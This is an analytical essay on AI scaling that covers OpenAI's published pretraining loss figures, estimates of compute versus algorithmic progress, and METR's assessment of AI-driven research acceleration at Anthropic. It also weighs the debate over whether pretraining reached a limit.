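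The trend often reversed at a larger scale. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on PaLM models trained with up to five times as much compute as any model in the contest. Performance kept getting worse on only four tasks, and on six it fell at first and then recovered. Extrapolating from the contest's models would have given the wrong direction on most of the tasks. Still, the prize refuted the simplest version of the claim, that bigger models are better at everything, and the failures it found matter in practice, such as ignoring an instruction in favour of a familiar phrase.

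### The levels OpenAI reported

For years, the public could not compare the leading models' abilities with their loss, because companies had stopped publishing the numbers. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, released some of them as part of a proposal for common limits on development. Pachocki describes pretraining as the stage that creates a model's abilities, and prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways of drawing them out.

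OpenAI measured the log-perplexity, or loss, of its base models (models before any post-training) on a fixed sample of its own code that the models did not train on. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the testing organisation METR, counts 13 of these models since GPT-3.5. The middle column below, calculated from the loss, gives the (geometric) average probability that a model assigned to the correct next token.

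| Log-perplexity | Average probability | What OpenAI reports at this level |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 holds a fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 reasons usefully step by step |
| below 0.8 | over 45% | major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | 47% | answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.7 | about 50% | new abilities expected, but OpenAI doesn't know which |

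These small differences compound with each token. Over a typical stretch of 100 tokens of code, a model at 0.76 assigns the actual text about ten billion times the probability that a model at 0.99 does.

Pachocki stresses that it was "not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these levels, and he says the same about the next ones. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026), he also warned that OpenAI may not be testing for the abilities that arrive between 0.68 and 0.7. People had sometimes guessed which ability would appear but not at what level. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern predicted that fully trained models of PaLM's size would have new, though perhaps unknown, abilities. He named mathematics as a possible surprise because automated theorem proving might be close to a sudden improvement, but he could not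 say how low the loss would have to be.

Mathematics is the most persuasive case in the essay because OpenAI set the test before its models could pass it, rather than noticing an ability afterwards and matching it to a number. The company had been giving its models open problems for over a year. After an upgrade to a model at about 0.76, answers began to arrive one after another in a single Slack thread.

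The rest of the table is weaker evidence that scale produces new abilities. It comes from one company and one kind of text, and Pachocki matched abilities to levels after the fact. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, was struck by how well the figures track the models' perceived performance, but wanted to see them plotted against training compute. OpenAI plotted them against time, so the graph can't show how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods or data. Because the test text is code, a developer could probably lower the score by putting more code into the training mix, a change Raschka expects to bring future gains. Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small.

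Post-training changed at the same time as pretraining, and it can make a model much more capable without changing the loss. Jared Kaplan, whose 2020 paper set out OpenAI's scaling laws and who is now chief science officer at Anthropic, argued this on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He agrees that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. A Chinese news article on the essay, IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), reports his figures. The ability score comes from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of what models can do.

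| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The models o1 and o3 had extra training in step-by-step reasoning. They scored far above GPT-4o despite having almost the same loss, and also above GPT-4.5, which predicts text better than either. Pachocki accepts the general point, which Mint's *Explained* (2026) includes in his list of the measure's weaknesses, along with the fact that nobody knows the lowest possible loss on this text.

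The ten-step calculation helps explain the gap. It assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail, but a model that writes out its reasoning can go back and correct an error. Its success on a long task then depends on how well it uses its extra tokens as well as on how well it predicts each one. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), researchers at METR have offered a similar explanation, which they call a hypothesis, for why two broad indexes of ability show no sudden change to match the sharp fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026.

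### A forecast from 2021

Most accounts of which abilities came with scale were written after those abilities appeared. The essay by nost is a useful exception, because he wrote it in July 2021 and posted it that November, a year before ChatGPT. He accepted most of Gwern's case for scaling, including the idea that a model which had mastered every pattern in its text would have a large share of human abilities. He disagreed about the speed of progress, because GPT-3 had not convinced him that an affordable increase in size makes a model noticeably smarter.

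His reason was that the training loss penalises a model most where it predicts worst, so extra capacity goes first to its weakest areas, and all skills should improve gradually together. He had also read tens of thousands of samples from models of many sizes, and he thought the larger ones made the same senseless mistakes, but less often. In one GPT-3 plot summary of a Harry Potter film, Dumbledore dies and later turns up alive in the hospital wing. He predicted that GPT-4 would make such mistakes a little less often.

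So he expected future models to be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate the routine language work that GPT-3 could almost do, but they would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not. They would get better at writing text that sounds like abstract reasoning, but this would lead to little.

He was right that loss would keep falling and that the models would have a large impact, but wrong about reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-4 could reason productively step by step, which led it to train models specifically to do so. Its later models have answered open questions in mathematics. There was evidence against his doubts about sudden jumps even before he posted the essay. In a note added that November, he acknowledged early BIG-Bench results in which two tasks suddenly became possible at around 100 billion parameters, and said he no longer fully endorsed everything he had written.

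Part of his forecast looks better if reinforcement learning, rather than model size, produced much of the later progress, and he has argued something close to this himself. In a 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of short posts, he dates a doubling in the pace of OpenAI's progress to the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, and suspects that Anthropic's similar speed-up in late 2025 had the same cause. He would still be wrong about GPT-4, which came before both speed-ups.

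His complaint about testing has held up better than his forecast. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, and o1, which was trained this way, scored far higher than GPT-4o despite having the same pretraining loss. It is unclear from the scores whether the extra training drew out abilities that GPT-4o already had or taught new ones.

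## How much progress comes from compute and how much from better methods?

A developer can improve a model by using more compute or by finding a method that uses compute better. The third claim in the scaling hypothesis is that extra compute and data explain more of AI's progress than better methods do. Researchers test this with a version of growth accounting, which economists use to work out how much of a country's growth comes from extra workers and machines and how much from better technology.

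### How the accounting works

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new technique reaches the same loss as an old one with a third of the compute, efficiency has tripled. Multiplying efficiency by physical compute, the FLOP that the chips actually perform, gives effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency.

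A run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the new technique therefore counts as 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the old one.

Because the two factors multiply, researchers compare them in logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Suppose physical compute grows 4 times a year and efficiency grows 3 times. Effective compute then grows 12 times a year, and

ln 12 = ln 4 + ln 3, or 2.485 = 1.386 + 1.099.

Compute's share of the growth is 1.386 / 2.485, or about 56%.

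### Estimates of the yearly gain

Physical compute is easier to measure than efficiency, which researchers have to infer from how well models perform. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of notable models was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used Chinchilla's formula for loss to estimate the gain from better methods. They let the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data grow by a fixed percentage each year, and fitted the formula to about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. If a newer model predicted text better than an older one of the same size with the same amount of data, they attributed the difference to better methods. After trying about 90 versions of the formula, they found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95%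 confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval corresponds to a yearly efficiency gain of 1.8 to 5.3 times.

Compute still contributed more over that period. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the totals from this work at a factor of about 10 million for compute and 22,000 for efficiency. On a log scale, compute accounts for about 62% of the combined gain.

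These figures are based on loss, so they leave out the gains from post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, uses test scores instead. A single test is useful for only a short time, because very weak models all score near 0% and very strong ones near 100%. The team therefore gave each of about 200 models a capability rating and each of about 40 tests a difficulty and a slope, much as chess ratings rank both players and puzzles. A model's expected score rises along an S-shaped curve with that slope as its capability passes the test's difficulty. This puts models that took different tests on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By comparing the index with training compute, the team estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

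At that rate, with compute growing 4.1-fold a year, compute's share of progress is about 44%. The table applies the same calculation to other estimates, including two for the whole training process from the review of evidence in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

| Source of the estimate | What it covers | Efficiency gain per year | Compute's share |
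|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, small models | 1.5 times | 78% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, largest models | 2.5 times | 61% |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pretraining | about 3 times | 56% |
| Cunningham and colleagues, lower figure | Whole training process | 3.5 times | 53% |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Finished models | about 6 times | 44% |
| Cunningham and colleagues, higher figure | Whole training process | 10 times | 38% |

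Some estimates are far outside this range. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks which model has reached each level of capability with the least compute so far. A reply on the forum LessWrong attributes most of the result to a few models, such as Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, whose developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Almost any later model of the same ability will look like a huge improvement on them.

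The middle estimates are also uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Newer models also tend to be larger, so a fit can attribute gains from a model's size to its date. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that correcting for this might reduce the 22,000-fold gain about tenfold. That would raise compute's share for 2012–2023 only from 62% to 68%, because the shares are calculated from logarithms, so a tenfold error changes them little when the totals are this large. In November 2026, Epoch AI rebuilt its index on a new statistical model, which its *Our latest work* describes as giving better-justified uncertainty estimates. The sixfold figure comes from the older version.

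So the third claim holds up fairly well for pretraining up to 2023. For finished models in recent years, compute and methods look about equally important, and the data don't show which matters more.

### Better methods that need scale

Adding the two shares assumes that a better method helps by the same factor at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain and found that this assumption is often false.

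Researchers replaced the modern components of a small transformer with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the improvements made a modern transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the network design that transformers replaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with estimates from other papers included, the total gain for small models was less than 100-fold.

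Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods that help more as models grow. When the team trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, the transformers' loss fell faster with added compute. LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute as transformers to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Chinchilla's advice on model size also matters more at larger scale, since it nearly matches Kaplan's for small models but not for large ones.

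Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, the team estimated a 352-fold gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers and a 3.7-fold gain from the Chinchilla correction. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold total gain the team could account for.

Suppose nobody had invented any new methods after 2017, but developers had kept training larger transformers. Each year their models would have looked more efficient compared with an LSTM trained with the same compute, even though they would have been no more efficient than a 2017 transformer trained with that compute. Some of what looks like a steady stream of inventions may therefore be an old invention that helps more as training compute grows.

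Any single percentage for compute's share of progress is hard to interpret, because the transformer and the extra compute made each other more useful. The extra compute would have produced much less progress without the transformer, which would have reduced compute use only modestly at smaller scales. This also gives some support to Sutton's argument that the methods that win are the ones that can use more computation.

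However, the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3, and a small error in the slope grows over such a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues also don't know which recipe each developer followed between 2020 and 2022. The idea that most improvements don't change the slope is better supported, because Baidu's researchers had found the same in 2017.

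If this pattern holds, it favours developers with large budgets. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how smaller developers catch up with the leaders, notes that progress of this kind gives a bigger multiplier to developers who train with more compute.

### What counts as a method

The line between scale and method also depends on how data is classified. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts improvements in data quality and training techniques as efficiency gains, along with better algorithms. Epoch AI thinks most of the gain might come from better data, which would make "algorithmic progress" a misleading name. But Amodei included the quality and breadth of data in his list of things to scale, so someone following his list would count better data as scaling, while Epoch AI counts it as method.

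Counting data with compute instead of with methods can reverse the result. If, for illustration, better data accounted for half of the sixfold yearly gain on a log scale, compute alone would still account for 44% of the growth, but compute and data together would account for 72%.

Finding a better method takes compute too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent only about 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 on final training runs, and the rest on experiments and training that didn't feed directly into a released model. Estimates for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, an open model family, are similar. The accounting credits a successful new method entirely to ideas, though its developer may have needed thousands of chips to distinguish it from methods that failed. Research staff at the leading laboratories also grew by an estimated two to three times a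 year, so past growth alone can't show whether staff or compute mattered more.

### Can researchers replace compute?

Whether a laboratory with many more researchers but no more chips would find better methods faster depends on how well researchers can substitute for compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how far firms shift from one input to another when relative prices change. If σ is 2.58 and compute becomes half as expensive relative to wages, a laboratory will use about six times as much compute per researcher. If σ is 0, it will keep the ratio fixed, because more of one input is no use without more of the other.

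The table uses a standard formula to calculate research effort from σ. It assumes that labour and compute start out equally important, and that the laboratory then gets 100 times the labour with the same compute.

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged |
| 0.5 | about 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2.58 | about 35 times |

When σ is 0.5, even infinitely many researchers could only double the effort. Values below 1 mean that compute eventually becomes a bottleneck.

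People who expect a high σ argue that more thinking can replace many experiments, because researchers can choose experiments more carefully and test ideas on small models first. Sceptics reply that researchers must eventually confirm an idea in a run near full size. The transformer's steep curve gives some support to both sides. A single small test would have badly understated its advantage, but Gundlach and colleagues detected the steeper slope with a series of tiny models.

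Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got opposite answers from two reasonable models.

In the first version, the input is FLOP. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratories bought so much more of it that wages fell as a share of spending. Firms behave this way when one input can replace the other, and the estimate of σ is 2.58. In the second version, the input is the number of experiments near the size of the best current models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet the laboratories spent a growing share of their money on experiments. The estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from 0.

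The data consist of only 27 observations from four companies. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every laboratory always used a third as much compute for research as for training, because a news report had given that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a much higher research share, 90%, for the same company and year, partly because that estimate counts every run that did not feed into a released product. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

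### Does better judgement save compute?

A more direct approach is to give researchers the same compute and see how far each one gets. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) did this with AI models and human experts to test experimental taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them.

Each of the eight tasks was an open-ended problem in AI research, such as selecting pretraining data or defending a model against hostile prompts. The model under test described experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same in every run, wrote the code and reported the results, so programming skill did not affect the score. Each run used one H100, a common AI chip, and ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time. The 24 human experts, many from leading laboratories, worked under the same rules and had no AI help in designing experiments.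 Jaffe and Sherburn used the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline.

If the expert needed 40 chip hours to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model's compute multiplier was 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025, and has since doubled about every 3 months.

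This is good evidence that judgement can save compute, at least on small problems. But the quality of the models' final results has kept doubling every 14.6 months, without a similar speed-up, so newer models reach a given result sooner but don't yet get much further. The compute multiplier also measures serial compute, so a value of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time on the same chip. That is different from needing half as many chips, because more time allows more rounds of learning from results. The tasks were also easy to check and gave quick feedback, and 40 hours on one chip is far less compute than a leading laboratory uses in its experiments.

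The budget also excluded the compute the models used for their own reasoning, so some of the saving on experiments came from using compute elsewhere. The result still holds, since a run with Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic had given its researchers access to internal data, unreleased models' results and staff from 12 August to 29 October. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes its caution that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems.)

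The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier reported 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

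METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up, although compute kept growing. If capability scores rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, and compute accounted for about 44% of Anthropic's progress before the speed-up, in line with the industry-wide estimate, then doubling the pace would cut compute's share to about 22%. Over METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times, the share would fall to between 34% and 15%.

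METR was less sure what did cause it. Its best guess was that about 80% of the current speed-up came from using AI in research, but it considered this number very uncertain, Infobae reports. It also thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and rarely makes advances on its own. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal Slack polls, staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR gave these polls very little weight, because people answered them quickly and one person's gain doesn't translate directly into a faster company.

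The comparison is also weakened because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster. Readers can't examine most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it from the public version. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also reports some disagreement within METR's team. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of the conclusions matched his own, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

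If the doubling is real, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than two times, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Better methods are only one source of progress, so if compute grows as before, methods must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about how much of this is due to AI. Researchers' labour is only one input to finding better methods. If labour and experiments matter equally and σ is 1, the gain in labour must be the square of the gain in methods, or about 4 to 9 times. The requirement rises, perhaps to 10 times, as the easy discoveries run out.

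Cotra notes that this is close to the 12 times staff reported. The match is weak support, because the polls are unreliable and the answer depends heavily on σ. If σ were 0.5 and both inputs mattered equally, no amount of extra labour could make research more than twice as fast with the same experiments. METR's finding is therefore some evidence against a severe compute bottleneck so far, unless Anthropic also ran many more experiments. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about this several times and was not confident.

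Cunningham and colleagues had asked in September whether such gains could keep accelerating with no growth in compute or staff. They calculated that this would require each extra point on the Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate since the arrival of coding agents was 9% per point, which is too low, though it seemed to be rising. Over ten points, research would become 2.4 times as fast at 9% per point, compared with 4 times as fast at 15%.

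They also describe how a burst of progress could stall. AI is likely to help most with problems where answers are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. If two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI makes one ten times as efficient without improving the other, the total cost falls by only 45%.

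## Did pretraining reach a limit?

In late 2024 many people in the industry concluded that larger pretraining runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains. If they were right, the scaling hypothesis had failed in its original form, because its supporters had proposed scaling pretraining. The loss figures that OpenAI released two years later show little improvement between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, followed by a steep drop in loss.

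### The case for a limit

The Information, a technology news site, reported in November 2024 that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Within days, Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist until that year, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. People took this seriously because he had been one of the earliest and strongest believers in scaling.

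Sutskever's argument was mainly about data. At a machine learning conference that December, he compared training text to fossil fuel. Chips and methods keep improving, he said, but "we have but one internet". Chinchilla's formula also implies that a fixed amount of data limits how much a larger model can improve. In November 2025 he told Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, and that the field was returning to an age of research, now with much bigger computers. He doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do.

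OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder who had since left, explained that each 0.5 increase in the version number meant roughly ten times the pretraining compute. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* puts GPT-4.5 at around five times the size of GPT-4o. Developers paid 15 to 30 times as much to use it as GPT-4o, but many users found the improvement subtle, and cheaper reasoning models beat it at mathematics. OpenAI stopped offering it to outside developers within five months.

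Some of the trouble was engineering. Lockwood reports in *GPT 4.5*, notes on a discussion among the staff who trained the model, that training performance was far below prediction early in the run. The team had already done several very large trial runs to reduce the risk. It kept fixing problems during the main run, and the estimated finish moved from two years away to something achievable.

Patel (2026), in *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, names adding bias and breaking causality as the two main ways a training run can go wrong. He illustrates the second with models that contain many sub-networks, called experts. A router scores how well each token suits each expert. If each token goes to the experts that score highest for it, the problem doesn't arise. But if each expert instead receives the highest-scoring tokens from the whole passage, whether it receives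 an early token can depend on words that come later. The model then has information about later words during training that it won't have when it writes text, so its training loss looks better than it should.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had criticized neural networks for decades, had made a broader case in his 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". He argued that scaling laws are observations that might stop holding, and that predicting words better is different from understanding them. He wanted developers to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and programs.

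Many researchers shared some of these doubts. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey with 475 respondents, most of them academics. About three-quarters thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual work. This doesn't show that pretraining had reached a limit, though the survey is often cited as evidence that it had. A respondent could expect loss to keep falling for years and still think that scaling would not be enough.

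### What would count as a limit?

People who spoke of a wall in these years didn't always mean the same thing. Some meant that loss had stopped following the scaling laws. Others meant that loss was still falling as predicted but users no longer noticed much benefit, or that the next increase in scale would cost more than it was worth. In that last case, a developer could stop scaling even though the scaling laws still held.

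Even a bend in the loss curve is hard to interpret. Lang, in *Leon Lang's Shortform*, points out that a model's loss has two parts:

loss = H + K

H is the floor, also called the entropy of the text. K is the gap between the model and a perfect predictor, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Only K can fall to zero. If K follows a perfect power law, it makes a straight line on logarithmic axes, but the total loss, H + K, still flattens as it approaches H. Suppose H is 0.6 and each tenfold increase in compute halves K, from 0.4 to 0.2 and then to 0.1. The total loss goes from 1.0 to 0.8 to 0.7. The second step looks half as good as the first, although both halved K.

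Nobody knows H, the floor on loss, for OpenAI's code. Mint reports that the company expects apparent progress to slow near this floor, while smaller reductions in loss correspond to larger gains in intelligence.

A rough calculation from GPT-4.5's loss could easily have misled a careful observer into thinking pretraining was nearly finished. Under the corrected version of Chinchilla's formula, ten times the compute removes about a third of the gap between a model's loss and the floor. In OpenAI's figures, GPT-4's loss is about 0.91 and GPT-4.5's is 0.876, a fall of 0.034. If GPT-4.5 used ten times the compute and this fall was a third of the gap, then GPT-4 was only about 0.10 above a floor of about 0.81.

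But OpenAI has since trained a model with a loss of about 0.76 on the same text, so the floor can't be 0.81. GPT-4.5 must have fallen short for other reasons, such as the recipe, the training data or how the run was carried out. The calculation can't show exactly what went wrong, because the formula comes from DeepMind's web text rather than OpenAI's code, and Karpathy's factor of ten is approximate.

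### How METR fitted OpenAI's curve

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the figures for METR two days after OpenAI published them. They plotted the losses of the 13 models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines:

- before the break, L(t) = L* + 0.022 × (t* − t)
- after the break, L(t) = L* − 0.156 × (t − t*).

Here, t is the date in years, t* is the date of the break and L* is the loss at that date. This kind of fit finds the break date and two slopes that together give the smallest errors. The best-fitting break is in February 2026, and the second line is 7.1 times as steep as the first. METR left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit but included it on the graph.

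At the later rate, loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months. At the earlier rate that would have taken more than five years.

The estimated acceleration of 7.1 times is uncertain. According to Techkoll, METR has since put it at between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. Fitting two lines means estimating four numbers (two slopes, a date and a height) from only 13 models, and the steeper line is based on less than a year of models.

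The fit also smooths over a large early drop. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone, roughly the total decline the first line shows from 2022 to early 2026. The earlier data therefore look more like one large step followed by a plateau than a slow, steady decline. If OpenAI's loss tends to fall in steps, the 2026 drop could be the next one, and a straight line through it would exaggerate the lasting change in pace.

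Part of the plateau also comes from plotting by release date. Kaplan gives GPT-4o and o1 the same loss, about 0.904, which suggests that o1 is GPT-4o's base model with more post-training. A company that keeps releasing products built on one base model will produce a flat line, whether or not it could have trained a better one. IT之家 reports that three successive Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, also had almost identical losses.

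### Why did loss fall so fast in 2026?

The simplest explanation is that OpenAI used much more compute. If so, the break should disappear when loss is plotted against compute instead of time. OpenAI has not published the compute, so the table gives estimates of how much it would have needed to reduce loss from 0.90, roughly o3's level, to 0.76. The estimates use the same corrected formula and assume no improvement in methods. The floors are guesses, but they must lie below 0.68, the lowest loss OpenAI expects in its next group of models.

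| Assumed floor | Increase in compute needed |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | about 4 times |
| 0.50 | about 11 times |
| 0.60 | about 34 times |
| 0.65 | about 100 times |

The answer depends almost entirely on how much OpenAI increased its pretraining compute, which is not publicly known. Any of these increases would have been possible, though. Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows about fourfold each year, which implies an increase of more than a hundredfold between GPT-4's release and late 2026. If OpenAI kept to that trend and put the compute into pretraining, compute alone could account for the whole fall.

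Anthropic's figures fit this explanation less well. IT之家, citing Kaplan's article, reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, and many used far less. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-4's training used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so most of these models used less than five times the compute of a model from 2023. Better methods and data must account for much of the improvement since then. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, said in comments quoted by Mowshowitz that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently.

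gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, combines compute with a backlog of research. On this account, OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its researchers kept finding better methods in the meantime, but no successful large run put them to use. OpenAI then solved its pretraining problems and applied two years of improvements at once. It also had a hardware overhang, a stock of chips that it had not yet used for a large training run, so it could scale up several times in quick succession.

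The dates fit this explanation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. METR's break falls at almost the same time. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so there was time for a few overlapping runs. gw doesn't claim that this definitely happened, but calls it the null hypothesis that other explanations have to beat, and faults METR for leaving it out of the report.

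If gw is right, the average over the whole period is more informative than either of METR's slopes. Loss fell by around 0.04 a year, from GPT-4's 0.91 in March 2023 to about 0.76 in late 2026. That is nearly twice the rate before the break and about a quarter of the rate after it. If gw is right, progress would also slow again once the backlog ran out.

If the cause is instead that AI systems now find many of the improvements, the fall should continue or speed up, and other developers with strong models should see it too. The timing counts against this as the main cause of the break. Developers settle most of a model's recipe before a training run that takes months, so much of the research behind a model released in February 2026 dates from 2025 or earlier, when AI agents were less capable. AI could have contributed more to the later models.

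OpenAI explains the 2026 acceleration much as gw does. According to the Free Press Journal, the company credits it mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, in a footnote to Pachocki's post. The company adds that AI has already had meaningful input into the design of its latest models. OpenAI knows far more about its training runs than any outsider. Pachocki was also arguing that AI-driven research could soon bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining. Crediting the 2026 fall mainly to AI would have helped that argument, so the company's account is somewhat more credible because it runs against its interest.

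Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. One possible cause is the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss is an average per token, so a tokenizer that cuts the same code into fewer, longer pieces raises the loss on each piece. If the new tokenizer produced, hypothetically, 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. Unless OpenAI corrected for the change, real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o could therefore be missing from the figures. The change would make the plateau look flatter than it was, but it couldn't produce a steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI switched again, to a tokenizer that cuts text into more pieces.

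The other possibility is that the loss fell because the test text was code. A developer that trains on more code will get a lower loss on code without its models improving as much at anything else. OpenAI did choose this kind of test before the loss fell. *OpenAI opens up about Pre training GPT 4 5*, an article from Weights & Biases, which makes tools for training models, describes how the GPT-4.5 team judged progress by perplexity on internal code. The team kept that code out of the training data because large models had often already seen public test questions. So OpenAI didn't pick the test afterwards to make 2026 look good, but it may have shifted its training mix towards code.

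Cotra said she hoped other companies would follow OpenAI's example, and on 4 December Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve. Techkoll reports that METR then updated its analysis. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's curve. This may be partly because OpenAI's curve was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies use different test data, so their loss values can't be compared directly, but the shapes of the curves are still evidence about each explanation.

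| Explanation | What it predicts | What Anthropic's data suggest |
|---|---|---|
| More compute | No break when loss is plotted against compute | Most 2026 models used modest amounts of compute |
| Research backlog | A one-time catch-up at OpenAI, then slower progress | In favour: Anthropic had no similar plateau before 2026 |
| AI-assisted research | Continued acceleration at several developers | Weakly in favour: a faster fall in 2026 here too |
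| Artefact of OpenAI's test | No faster fall on other test data | Weakly against, for the same reason |

The evidence suggests that OpenAI's speed-up came mainly from a backlog of research and a stock of unused compute, with some help from AI. Anthropic's smaller speed-up is harder to explain this way. In a separate study, METR guessed that AI caused most of Anthropic's current speed-up, but it measured finished models rather than pretraining loss.

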